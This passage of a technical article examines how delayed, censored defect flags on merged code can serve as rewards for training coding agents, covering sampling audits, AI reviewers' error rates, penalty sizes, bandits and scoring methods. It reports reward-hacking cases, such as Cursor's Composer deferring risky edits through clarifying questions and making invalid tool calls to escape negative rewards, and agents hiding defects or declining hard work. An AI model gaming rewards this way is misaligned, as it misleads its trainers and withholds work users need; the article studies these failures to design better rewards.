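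Bird and colleagues cite a result by Zadrozny that biased selection can be properly corrected only when the selection process is known. For defect discovery, the trainer has to estimate that process, and mistakes have large effects when the probabilities are small. If people have found only 2% of the defects in some kind of code, each flag counts as 50 defects, so one mistaken flag adds 50 defects that do not exist. If people had no chance of finding any, weighting cannot recover the missing defects.

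### Inspecting a random sample

The strongest remedy is the audit described earlier, in which people inspect a random sample of unflagged changes. The sample does not depend on who uses the code or how long its bugs take to surface. If inspectors find defects in 8 of 100 changes, the estimated defect rate among unflagged changes is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%.

Sampling each kind of code separately would correct the error in the earlier example. If inspectors checked 400 changes of each kind at day 90 and missed nothing, they would find about 34 defective changes in the heavily used code and 65 in the rarely used code. Adding the hidden defects to the flagged ones gives a total defect rate of about 20% for both kinds. With only 100 inspections of each kind, the intervals for the two hidden defect rates would overlap.

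If inspectors catch only 70% of defects, they will measure a true hidden rate of 11.4% as 8%. Inspection is also slow, especially for outsiders. For *A Practical Human Labeling Method for Online Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Song, Minku and colleagues (2023) had four experts check data from 14 GitHub projects. The experts judged only whether commits fixed bugs, because someone new to a project would need far too long to judge whether a change had introduced one, if they could do it at all. The project's own developers are better placed to inspect changes, preferably soon after writing them.

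### Inspecting only the suspicious changes

Song and colleagues studied a plan that takes less effort. When a classifier predicts that a new change is defective, the developer inspects it immediately and the classifier learns from the answer. Changes predicted to be clean go through the usual waiting period, which was 15 days in this study. In the experiment, Song and colleagues simulated the developers' answers using labels from SZZ, with errors added at chosen rates.

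Early labels raised the G-mean in 11 of the 14 projects. The median gain was only about 1%, but in wp-Calypso the G-mean rose from 0.55 to 0.62. The plan was still significantly better than waiting when inspectors mislabeled up to 10% of the defective changes as clean, and it did about as well as waiting even when they mislabeled 80%. The improvement in the Matthews correlation coefficient, another measure of accuracy, was significant with up to 40% mislabeled.

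To save effort, they tried inspecting changes with a probability equal to the classifier's confidence, meaning the difference between its probabilities for "defective" and "clean". A change with a 68% predicted chance of being defective has a confidence of 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, so the developer has a 36% chance of inspecting it. This cut inspections by about half without a significant loss of accuracy. It also found more defects than choosing half of the suspicious changes at random. In Django, a Python web framework, the selected changes included 47% of all defective ones, compared with 31% for random selection.

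Inspecting the least confident predictions instead produced a better classifier with even less effort. Song and colleagues rejected that option because developers would spend more time on defect-free changes and miss more defects. A trainer who wants a better reward model might still choose it.

None of these plans gives a fair estimate of the hidden defect rate. Suppose 80 of 1,000 unflagged changes are defective, and a classifier selects 200 changes that include 50 of those 80. Inspectors find that 25% of the selected changes are defective, about three times the true rate of 8%. The other 800 changes, which nobody inspects, contain the 30 defects that the classifier cannot recognize.

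The solution is to give every change some chance of inspection. If developers inspect all 200 suspicious changes and a random 80 of the other 800, they should find about 50 defects in the first group and three in the second. Counting each of those three as ten gives the correct total of 80 defects. This is inverse-probability weighting again, but the trainer sets the probabilities instead of estimating them.

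### AI reviewers as inspectors

An AI reviewer can inspect every change for a few cents, but recent tests show high error rates. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that other agents had written for Django. All had passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later check of the labels. The models could run code and write their own tests. Each worked at several effort settings, which control how much a model does before answering.

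| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

The true miss rates may be lower, because the original requests for 32 of the 55 wrong patches may not have required the behavior that the stronger tests checked. Repeating a review is unlikely to help much, since Opus gave the same verdict on all 20 patches that it reviewed a second time at high effort.

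*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to inspecting merged changes by asking AI reviewers to comment on 174 pull requests that had introduced a real defect. The best systems found about a third of the known defects, and the commercial product Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The benchmark includes only defects that a language model judged detectable from the code, so the share of all hidden defects found could be lower. Newer models might find more, since the best systems used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which are about a year old. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) also found that AI reviewers missed many defects in reviews with several rounds.

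Agreement among AI reviewers can also be misleading. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, agreed on a security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that did not exist. A single practical test disproved the claim. A trainer should therefore ask the reviewer for a test that demonstrates the failure, and check that the project requires the behavior being tested.

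#### Combining AI and human inspection

If the reviewer's error rates are known, the trainer can correct for them. Let r be the share of changes that it rejects, s the share of defective changes that it rejects, and f the share of sound changes that it rejects. The defect rate is then

(r − f) / (s − f)

With Opus at high effort, s is 55% and f is 5.7%. If 8% of unflagged changes are defective, Opus would reject about 9.6% of them, and more than half of those rejected would be sound. The formula recovers the 8% only if f is accurate, but f is estimated from two rejections among 35 correct patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 19%. If f were 2%, the estimated defect rate would be about 15%, and if f were above 9.6%, the estimate would be negative.

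People therefore need to check a sample of the AI's verdicts on the same codebase, including changes the AI accepted. Shen and colleagues warn that rechecking only the cases where a reviewer disagrees with the existing label overstates the reviewer's accuracy, because correcting those labels can only raise its measured accuracy.

Suppose Opus reviews 1,000 unflagged changes for about $120, and 80 of them are defective. It would reject about 44 of the defective changes and 53 of the sound ones. If people inspect all 97 rejected changes and a random 100 of the 903 accepted ones, they should find about 44 defects in the first group and four in the second. Each of those four represents about nine defects among all the accepted changes, so the estimated total is 44 plus 36, or 80. Inspecting 197 changes at random would estimate the defect rate almost as precisely but find only about 16 defects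 instead of 48. The main benefit of the AI reviewer here is more confirmed defects to train on.

### Changes that nobody merged

A change that maintainers reject has no time at risk and can't be flagged after a merge. Leaving out rejected changes is harmless only if acceptance is unrelated to hidden quality, given the recorded features. That is unlikely, because reviewers reject some changes for faults that no recorded feature captures. They also reject sound work, and Peralta and colleagues could attribute only about a third of rejections to clear failures by the agent.

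This gap matters because an agent in training will produce some changes that maintainers would have rejected, and a reward model fitted to merged changes has no outcome data for changes like these. Song and colleagues studied only accepted changes and caution that their results may not apply to rejected ones.

If maintainers merge 700 of 1,000 proposed changes and 20% of the merged ones are defective, the defect rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 14% to 44%, depending on how many of the 300 rejected changes are defective. The trainer can narrow this range by restoring the project to its state when the agent proposed each change, running the tests, and having people examine a random sample of the rejected changes. If 40 of 100 sampled changes are defective, the estimated defect rate for all 1,000 is 26%.

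## Computing a reward and using it in training

Suppose a sound change is worth 1 to the team and a defective one costs 3. If q is the probability that a change is defective, given its features and its time without a flag, the expected reward is

R = (1 − q) · 1 + q · (−3) = 1 − 4q

In the running example, q is 20% when a change is merged, so every change starts with a reward of 0.20. As long as nobody flags the change, its reward rises to 0.39 by day 30, 0.66 by day 90 and 0.87 by day 180. If someone flags it, q becomes 1 and the reward drops to −3.

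### Waiting sharpens rewards without raising the average

On day 30, the 943 unflagged changes each get a reward of 0.39 and the 57 flagged ones each get −3. The average over all 1,000 is 0.20, the same as at the merge. Counting every unflagged change as correct gives an average of 0.77, which falls as people find more defects.

| Days since merge | Reward of an unflagged change | Average over all changes | Average if unflagged changes count as correct | Share of final variance |
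|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 30 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 24% |
| 90 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 58% |
| 180 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 84% |

The last column shows what a team gains by waiting. At the merge, all 1,000 changes have the same reward, so the rewards contain no information about which ones are good. Once people have found every defect, 800 changes have a reward of 1 and 200 have −3. By day 30, the variance of the rewards is already 24% of its final value. Waiting separates good changes from bad ones, but it doesn't make the agent look better or worse overall if the estimates of q are right.

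### How large the penalty should be

The penalty determines how much risk the agent should accept. If a defective change gets a reward of −b, the expected reward is 1 − (1 + b)q, where q is the probability of a defect. This is positive only if q is below 1/(1 + b). With a penalty of 3, the limit is 25%. Complicated changes are defective 32% of the time, so their average reward is −0.28, while routine changes average 0.68. An agent that gets 0 for declining a task would then learn to decline complicated work. With a penalty of 1, the limit is 50% and complicated changes average 0.36.

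Cursor ran into this problem with Composer, although its rewards came from users' immediate responses. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward. A team that penalizes defects should likewise track how often its agent declines or postpones work, and set b from the actual harm from a defect relative to the value of a finished task.

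### Four ways to turn survival into reward

The expected reward is one of several designs, and each can reward something the team did not intend.

| Design | When the agent is rewarded | What it rewards by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for each day without a flag | Daily | Old changes and defects that surface slowly |
| Penalty proportional to the predicted hazard | Immediately | Code in which people find defects slowly |
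| Expected reward, revised as flags arrive | At the merge and at each revision | Changes whose defects surface later than the model assumes |
| Reward model fitted to censored records | Immediately | Any feature that the model mistakes for quality |

The simplest method rewards a change for each day it goes unflagged. Suppose the reward is 1/180 per day for up to 180 days. Versions A and B of the agent are equally good, but A's changes are 180 days old and have received 0.89 on average, while B's are 30 days old and have received only 0.16. Waiting until every change is 180 days old removes this bias toward older changes but leaves another. A sound change then receives reward for 180 days, a defect that takes 90 days on average to surface receives it for an average of 78, and one that takes 360 days on average receives it for 142. The agent could therefore increase its reward by making its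 mistakes harder to find.

Bandit theory, which studies how to choose among options while learning about them, has a version of this problem in which the waiting time is the payoff. *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* (2025) traces this version to medical settings. A patient's survival time is worth maximizing for its own sake, unlike the time until someone finds a bug.

A penalty proportional to the hazard also depends on how quickly defects are discovered, not only on how common they are. If 20% of changes are defective, the hazard at the merge is 2.2 flags per day per 1,000 changes when defects take 90 days on average to surface, but 0.56 when they take 360. The agent's penalty would be four times as large in the first case, even though the defect rate is the same. Penalizing the predicted share of changes that will ever be flagged mostly avoids this.

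The expected reward accounts for the delay, but at each revision the agent must receive only the difference from the previous value. Giving the full amount each time would count the same code change several times. For an unflagged change, the agent receives 0.20 at the merge and another 0.19 at day 30. If someone flags the change on day 40, the agent loses 3.39, which brings the total to −3. The design also depends on a correct delay model. If the model assumes a mean delay of 90 days for code in which the true mean is 360, the average reward at day 90 is 0.50 instead of 0.20.

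A reward model avoids the wait. The trainer fits it to old records using one of the censored likelihoods described earlier, then uses it to estimate the probability of a defect as soon as the agent finishes an attempt. The model can score attempts that nobody merges, and a flag that arrives months later still improves its next version. This seems the most practical design for a coding agent that changes often. But the agent will find and exploit the model's errors, especially once the code it writes no longer resembles the code in the records.

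### Labels that arrive after the agent has changed

Reinforcement learning works best when it is *on-policy*, meaning that the current version of the model produced the attempts being scored. Cursor's five-hour cycle keeps its data fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and raise the risk of reinforcing a behavior past the point where it helps. At one release every five hours, a team would go through 144 versions in 30 days and 432 in 90, so a trainer who waits 90 days for flags and then rewards those changes directly would be training the current agent on the output of a much older version.

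The usual correction is to weight each old attempt by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old model. This weight is the product of the ratios for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the current model is 1% more likely to produce each token in a 1,000-token change, the weight is about 21,000. Training algorithms therefore apply the ratios to single tokens and cap them, which keeps training stable but corrects only part of the difference between the two models.

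With a reward model, the attempts are always current, but the evidence behind their scores is old and can go stale. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a different kind of task. Lin, Wang and colleagues trained a model to propose improvements to how other language models are trained. Testing one proposal could take about 45 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so they had another model, GPT-6 Sol, predict the gain based on 100 records of real experiments, and used its predictions as rewards.

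When the records stayed fixed, the predictor ranked 72% of pairs of proposals in the right order at training step 16, but only 37% at step 128, which is worse than guessing. In a second run, Lin and colleagues paused training four times to test some of the current model's proposals and add the results to the records. Accuracy at step 128 was then 61%.

One proposal shows how the collapse happened. The predictor predicted that a change to the optimizer of NanoChat, a model family, would help, but the change did harm. In the run with fixed records, training favored the change, and its share of the NanoChat proposals rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the run with new results, the first round of tests revealed the error, and the share fell to 8%.

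The choice of which proposals to test also mattered. Adding results for the proposals that the predictor rated highest led to an average gain of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte (a measure of prediction error), compared with 10.8 for testing the same number of the current model's proposals at random. Overestimates do the most damage among highly rated proposals, because training is about to reinforce those proposals.

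A reward model for code would probably need similar updates, but flags arrive too late to provide them. The closest substitute is to inspect the recent changes that the reward model rates highest, along with a random sample, and add the verdicts to its training data. *The Verification Horizon* argues generally that no fixed reward stays effective as a coding model improves, and that developers have to keep rebuilding it during training.

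### Comparing attempts at the same task

Many training methods compare several attempts at one task. The *advantage* of attempt i, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

This comparison can cancel the correction for censoring. Suppose a team merges four attempts at the same time, each in its own copy of a project, and someone flags one within 30 days. The table shows the result if q depends only on age.

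| | Three unflagged attempts | Flagged attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, counting unflagged as correct | 1 | −3 |
| Advantage | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Reward, corrected for age | 0.39 | −3 |
| Advantage | 0.58 | −1.73 |

The advantages are identical because all the unflagged attempts have the same age and so get the same correction. If nobody flags any of the four, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group under either method. In algorithms that skip the division by the standard deviation, the correction only makes the updates slightly smaller.

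The correction matters within a group only if q depends on the code itself. If two unflagged attempts are complicated and two are routine, the complicated ones each get a reward of −0.01 at day 30 and the routine ones each get 0.77, so training favors the routine ones. Correcting for age is still necessary when fitting the reward model, because the records come from changes of many ages.

#### When only one attempt is merged

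Maintainers usually merge only one solution to a problem, so there is no group of solutions to compare. A team can restore the project to its earlier state, have the agent make several new attempts, and score them all with the reward model. Or it can use a training method that doesn't need comparisons.

*The Verification Horizon* uses such a method, Span-KTO, to train on users' feedback. A language model judged 535,737 rounds of conversation with coding assistants by what the user wrote next. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the rounds drew a negative response, 3.5% drew a positive one, and 76.6% were neutral. Users tend to move on to their next request when the work is right and complain when it is wrong, so a neutral round resembles an unflagged change.

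For each stretch of the assistant's work that drew a clear response, Span-KTO measures how much more likely the model being trained is to produce it than the starting model was. It compares this relative likelihood with a running average, and training raises the likelihood for positive stretches and lowers it for negative ones. Neutral stretches don't count as successes, but the model still learns to imitate them, so it can pick up a fault that no user has noticed.

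A model trained with Span-KTO solved 59.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation of the same data. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Neither comparison included a version that counted neutral rounds as positive, so the gains can't be attributed to how Span-KTO handles those rounds.

A simpler method, which weights each stretch during imitation, was sensitive to the choice of weight. With equal weights, the average score on three benchmarks was 41.8%. A weight of 0.8 on negative stretches raised it to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and leaving those stretches out lowered it to 37.2%. Weighting merged changes by their probability of being sound could be just as sensitive, so it would need testing at several strengths.

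### One flag, many steps

A coding agent may read dozens of files, run commands and make many edits before it submits a change. A flag applies to the whole change, though most of those steps had nothing to do with the defect. The simplest approach gives every step the same reward and relies on many examples to average out the errors. The 110 reverts in 10,000 changes may be too few for that.

After SZZ identifies the faulty lines, the agent's logs can narrow the search to the step that wrote them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trace code in a similar way for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They link each pull request to its commits, and each commit to the segment of work that produced it. A segment runs from a user's request to the agent's report that it has finished. They score each segment by the share of its lines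 that remain in the final merged version, and leave it unscored when a link is ambiguous.

Only 4% of about 152,000 segments received a score. To learn from the rest, Wang and colleagues had a language model check every segment for 24 features, such as skipped tests, a misunderstood request or a frustrated reply from the user. They then trained a reward model, which they call a critic, to predict these features along with the outcome.

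They tested the critic by having it choose one of eight attempts at each benchmark task, using only tasks that some attempts had solved and others had not. It chose a correct attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a critic trained on outcomes alone and 57.9% for random choice. A critic trained only on benchmark results did worse than random choice, at 45.6%, and could not predict real outcomes at all, so a critic evidently needs data from real work to judge an agent's real work.

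The critic was less useful for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on three sets of segments, equal in number, and tested each version on 500 tasks. The model solved 233 tasks before fine-tuning, 239 after training on segments the critic chose, 252 after training on segments whose code had fully survived to the merge, and 231 after training on random segments. The critic's gain of six tasks over the original model could easily be due to chance.

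Tracing a flag to the step that wrote the faulty line can miss the original mistake. That step may have followed correctly from an earlier error, such as misreading the bug report. Features like those 24 could help identify such errors, and they are available immediately.

### Training on delayed consequences in a simulator

In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) simulated delayed consequences to avoid waiting for them. Their agent runs the buying desk of a produce wholesaler for 90 simulated days. If it fails to deliver a full order, the customer may order less for weeks. The records contain only what customers bought, so they omit sales lost when stock runs out.

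Current models handled this poorly. Only three of 16 earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. A closer analysis covered 323 runs from nine of the models in which customers reacted to short deliveries. The model wrote that its own shortfalls had caused the drop in orders in 21.4% of these runs, but it both wrote this and protected all its customers within three days in only 3.7% of the 323.

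Bansal and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, using recorded runs as starting points. They restored the business to its state on a morning between days 60 and 85, and the model played out the rest of the quarter four times from that point. Each new run received a reward of 1 if it finished with a higher profit than the original recording and 0 otherwise, and every decision in the run shared that reward.

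In a test on a business it had never seen, the model canceled its protection of customers 1.0 times per quarter after only four updates, down from 5.8 before training. The number of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three to one out of 12. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the improvement may not be real. The model still lost money overall, partly because it relied on expensive emergency purchases to keep its commitments.

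In a version that used profit in dollars as the reward, a run that crashed counted as a loss of $65,000. This lowered the group average so much that the other runs from the same state earned large positive advantages even when they had done badly. The share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% for the yes-or-no reward. A heavy penalty for flagged changes could have the same effect, because one flag in a group would raise the advantage of every unflagged attempt, including those with hidden defects.

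The simulator also has a rule that resembles the expected reward. At the end of the quarter, it subtracts an estimate of the sales the business will lose over the next 28 days because of earlier shortfalls. Without this rule, an agent could raise its score by delaying the damage until after the last day. Subtracting the expected harm of hidden defects from a merged change's reward closes the same loophole.

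The two problems otherwise differ because the simulator computes every outcome before training uses it. No record is censored, and the researchers can replay any morning. The study supports the idea that an agent can learn from delayed consequences, but it does not test a correction for missing outcomes.

### Choosing between versions while flags are pending

A team may also have to decide which of several agent versions should get the next task while most defects are still undiscovered. This is a *bandit* problem, in which a learner chooses one option, called an arm, in each round. The learner's *regret* is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm. It has to balance using the arm that looks best against learning more about the others.

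*Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) adapted this problem to Chapelle's model of advertising. It estimates an arm's conversion rate by dividing the number of conversions so far by a corrected count, in which each past choice is weighted by the chance that its outcome would have appeared by now. With this weighting, 1,000 merged changes that are 180 days old count as 865, and 1,000 that are 30 days old count as 283. Dividing the flags by these counts gives the correct defect rate, as the earlier corrections for age did.

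The correction also widens the learner's margin of uncertainty. The method chooses the arm with the best plausible result, and it multiplies each arm's margin by the ratio of the actual count to the corrected one. The margin is 3.5 times as wide as with complete outcomes for version B's 30-day-old changes, and 1.2 times as wide for version A's 180-day-old changes. A new version therefore keeps getting work until the team knows enough about it, without getting credit for having few flags.

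Vernade and colleagues compared this method with ignoring recent choices until a waiting period has passed. The two methods learn equally fast in the long run, but in simulations with a mean delay of 500 rounds and a cutoff of 1,000, the waiting method learned nothing for the first 1,000 rounds and took a long time to catch up. Coding agents are often replaced too soon for the long-run equality to matter, which favors using partial outcomes.

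The method requires a known delay distribution that is the same for every arm. Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, removed the need to know it. They ignore conversions that arrive after a fixed window, so every arm's estimated rate is too low by the same factor and the ranking stays correct. A longer window captures more conversions but adds to the regret in other ways. If the mean delay is known, they suggest a window twice as long as the mean, which always captures at least half of the conversions. In the running example, this window is 180 days and captures 86% of the defects.

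The ranking can fail if delays differ between arms. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) gives an extreme case in which an arm that always converts, but infinitely late, looks exactly like one that never converts. Similarly, an agent version whose defects never surface would look perfect.

In *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) studied delays that depend on the outcome. Code has such delays because people report defects but don't report that a change is sound. With these delays, the observed averages can rank the arms in the wrong order. Their algorithm makes no assumptions about the delays, but its guarantee depends on how long nearly all outcomes take to arrive. Separating two versions whose defect rates differ by four percentage points requires 99% of outcomes to arrive, which never happens for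 code because the outcomes of sound changes are never reported.

*Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) weakened this condition. Its method needs no reports from the best arm, and from each worse arm it needs reports on a share of outcomes only slightly above 1 minus that arm's gap to the best. For a version that is ten points worse than the best, that is still just over 90% of outcomes, including those of its sound changes. A team therefore has to either make assumptions about discovery delays or inspect some changes itself.

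A simpler result from Lancewicki and colleagues is useful in practice, although they proved it for delays that do not depend on the outcome. A learner that always picks the most promising arm can waste a whole delay period on each arm before feedback shows that the arm is worse. Dividing the work evenly and dropping an arm once it is clearly worse limits this waste to about one delay period in total. A team waiting for flags on several versions should do the same, unless one of them is already causing obvious trouble.

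### What developers train on today

Several companies have described how they use real outcomes to train or evaluate coding models, but all of them either stop tracking those outcomes early or do not say how long they track them.

| Account | Outcome used | When observation stops | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues, on Cursor's Composer | Users' responses to edits | Usually within an hour | Reward |
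| *The Verification Horizon*, on Qwen models | Users' next messages | End of the conversation | Preference training |
| Wang and colleagues, on OpenHands | Share of code in the final merged version | Merge | Reward model and data selection |
| GitHub, on Copilot completions | Characters that developers accept and keep | Not stated | Evaluation |

In an account that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, Cursor says it at first discarded training examples in which its model Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. A coding agent could similarly learn to make changes whose records end early or never begin, so a trainer should check whether the share of such records grows during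 training.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how GitHub moved away from acceptance as its main measure because optimizing it could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much accepted text developers keep, and that amount rose by 20% with its new model. It uses this measure to decide whether to release a model. Its reinforcement learning instead rewards code for being valid, relevant and helpful. An early version of that reward led the model to pad its suggestions with comments.

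Survival after the merge has been proposed as a reward, but its use has not yet been demonstrated. Integrity Studio's *Self-Optimizing Agentic Systems* (2026), a technical white paper, suggests rewarding agents based on whether their code survives for 21 days. In the running example, people would have found only 21% of the defects by then, so code containing the other 79% would earn the full reward. This reward would also penalize useful later edits, as the earlier comparisons of modifications and corrections showed.

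None of these accounts describes a correction for censoring. Qwen's neutral category comes closest, because it does not treat silence as approval, but it does not account for how long the silence has lasted. Companies may use such corrections without publishing them.

Many teams also improve their agents without changing the model's parameters. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, research and products currently favor updates to an agent's memories, skills and tools, because developers can inspect and reverse them. This helps when flags arrive late. If a defect surfaces after three months, a team can delete the stored instruction that led to it, but has no simple way to remove a single lesson from a trained model.

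## Testing the reward on old changes whose outcomes are known

Before training an agent with any of these methods, a team can test how well each one predicts hidden defects. The team picks a past date in its repository's history, hides everything after it, fits the methods to the remaining data, and compares their predictions with the flags that arrived later.

### Hiding the later history

The test has five steps:

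1. Choose a freeze date at least two and a half years ago.
2. Rebuild the record of every change merged before the freeze date as it stood on that day. SZZ may use only the fixes that developers had committed by then.
3. Fit each method to these records.
4. Take the changes merged in the six months after the freeze date. For each one, hide everything after day 30 and predict whether someone will flag it by the age of two years. Repeat with day 90 and day 180.
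5. Compare the predictions with the flags now on record.

Training on earlier changes and testing on later ones also prevents leakage between the two sets. The trainer can imitate a new agent version by repeating step 3 using only changes merged in the 30, 90 or 180 days before the freeze date.

Falessi and colleagues ran a similar test on Apache projects. They trained each classifier twice on the same classes and features, once with the labels known at the end of the training period and once with those known at the end of the project. Classifiers trained on the early labels found a smaller share of the defective classes, with a median drop of about 90%.

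They also tried a simple waiting period, removing from the training data every class labeled clean in the most recent releases. The table shows the average relative change compared with removing nothing.

| Recent releases affected | Precision | Share of defective classes found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +17% | +41% |
| 2 | −1% | +67% |
| 3 | −27% | +45% |
| 4 | −39% | +29% |

Dropping more than two releases left the classifiers with too little data, most of it old. Nobody seems to have run the same test on survival, PU and delayed-feedback models for defects.

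### Five methods on the same records

Suppose the trainer fits five methods to 1,000 changes from a new version, all 30 days old on the freeze date, and the numbers from the running example hold. Developers have flagged 57 of the changes so far and will have flagged 200 by the time the changes are two years old, so the correct prediction is 20%.

| Method | Predicted share flagged within two years | Failure exposed |
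|---|---|---|
| Unflagged counted as correct | 5.7% | Hidden defects count as successes |
| 90-day waiting period | None, because no change is old enough to be labeled clean | The method cannot use evidence from new versions |
| Survival model with a constant hazard | 76% | The model assumes that flags keep arriving at the early rate |
| PU classifier with the 57% label frequency of versions A and B pooled | 10% | The label frequency is wrong for changes of this age |
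| Delayed-feedback model | 20%, but 39% fits almost as well | Follow-up is too short to separate the defect rate from the delay |

The constant-hazard model fails because it extends the first month's rate over two years, although only 143 of the unflagged changes contain a defect. A Kaplan-Meier curve avoids this error but stops at day 30.

Results on a real repository will be less clear, so it helps to compare the methods in pairs. If the waiting period does better than naive labels, the early labels were hurting performance. If it does worse, its training data were probably too old or too few. If a survival model beats the waiting period, partial follow-up was worth using. If a delayed-feedback model beats the PU classifier, that suggests the label frequency varies with age. If errors differ between heavily and rarely used code, that suggests uneven detection. The trainer should also include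 the simple file-history baseline described earlier.

Even two years of flags miss defects that surface later or can't be traced to a change. A method loses points for correctly predicting a defect that nobody has found, so the test favors predicting discovery over predicting defects. Inspecting a random sample of the changes still unflagged after two years would show how much this matters. PU and delayed-feedback models estimate the probability of a defect, so the trainer must convert their estimates into probabilities of a flag within two years before scoring them.

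A shorter follow-up period can make the wrong classifier look best. *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (Ahluwalia, Di Penta and Falessi, 2020) compared 15 classifiers on 18 Apache projects, first with the labels available at the end of the test period and then with labels from much later. Across six measures, the classifier that scored best on the early labels also scored best on the later ones in only 49 of 108 cases. AUC was the least distorted measure, with a median error of 5% compared with more than 50% for the others, but choosing by AUC on the early labels still gave the wrong classifier in eight of the 18 projects.

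### Scoring the predictions

Let p be the predicted probability that someone will flag a change between ages s and t, such as day 30 and two years. Only changes still under observation and unflagged at age s count. *Dynamic prediction of an event using multiple longitudinal markers* (2024) defines AUC and the Brier score this way for medical predictions.

#### Calibration by age

Predictions are calibrated if about 10% of the changes given a 10% probability are later flagged. The trainer sorts the test changes into groups with similar predictions and compares each group's average prediction with its flagged share. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size:

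ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |flagged share in group b − average prediction in group b|

The trainer should calculate it separately for days 30, 90 and 180, because errors at different ages can cancel out. In the running example, the average prediction for unflagged changes should be about 15%, 8% and 3% at these ages. Groups must also be large, because even with 30 flags among 1,000 changes, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 4%.

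#### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. Lower scores are better. At day 30 in the running example, predicting 0 for all 943 unflagged changes scores 0.152, while predicting 15.2% for each scores 0.129. Giving complicated and routine changes their own correct probabilities lowers the score to 0.120. The score therefore improves both when the average prediction is right and when the predictions distinguish between changes with different risks.

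Some test changes will have no outcome because a team deleted them first. Let K(u) be the probability that a change under observation at age s has not been lost by age u. The censoring-weighted score, as *Source projection for calibrated transfer learning in survival prediction* (2026) writes it out, becomes

BS = (1/n) · [ Σ (1 − pᵢ)² / K(tᵢ) + Σ pᵢ² / K(t) ]

The first sum covers changes flagged at an age tᵢ between s and t, and the second covers changes still unflagged at t. The number n includes the deleted changes. Dividing by K is the same inverse-probability weighting used earlier to correct for lost records.

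These weights can mislead if they also have to correct for the download date. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, compared two ways of predicting when customers would leave a music streaming service. One was a survival model. The other dropped customers whose follow-up was too short, which biased it toward predicting that people would leave. Over long periods, the biased method scored better.

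Kvamme and Borgan show that the score becomes invalid when the features reveal when each record will end. An agent's version is such a feature, because it reveals roughly when the change was merged. In the extreme case, the model with the best score is one that predicts a flag for every change too recent to have full follow-up. Kvamme and Borgan solve this by scoring only cases whose follow-up could have lasted until t. The truncation test does this by using changes that are at least two years old, so the weights have to correct only for deletions.

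*Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) warns that dependent censoring can bias the usual estimate of the censoring weights. Censoring is dependent if teams delete code because it is failing, so in that case the trainer should also calculate the score twice, once counting every deleted change as flagged and once counting them all as unflagged.

#### Time-dependent AUC

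Time-dependent AUC is the probability that a change flagged between s and t had a higher prediction than one still unflagged at t:

AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ · [1(pᵢ > pⱼ) + ½ · 1(pᵢ = pⱼ)] / Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ

The index i runs over the flagged changes, j runs over the unflagged ones, and wᵢ is 1/K(tᵢ). 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in parentheses holds and 0 otherwise. The unflagged changes all have the same weight, so that weight cancels out.

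Separating complicated from routine changes gives an AUC of 0.69 at day 30, but AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. Concordance has the same limitation, so *The C-index illusion* (2026) adds D-calibration, which tests whether events fall evenly across the quantiles of the predicted survival curves. But *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026) found that even shuffled predictions passed this test when the models used only four time intervals. A discrete-time model with few intervals would have the same problem, so checking calibration at fixed ages is safer.

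### How well defect predictors are calibrated

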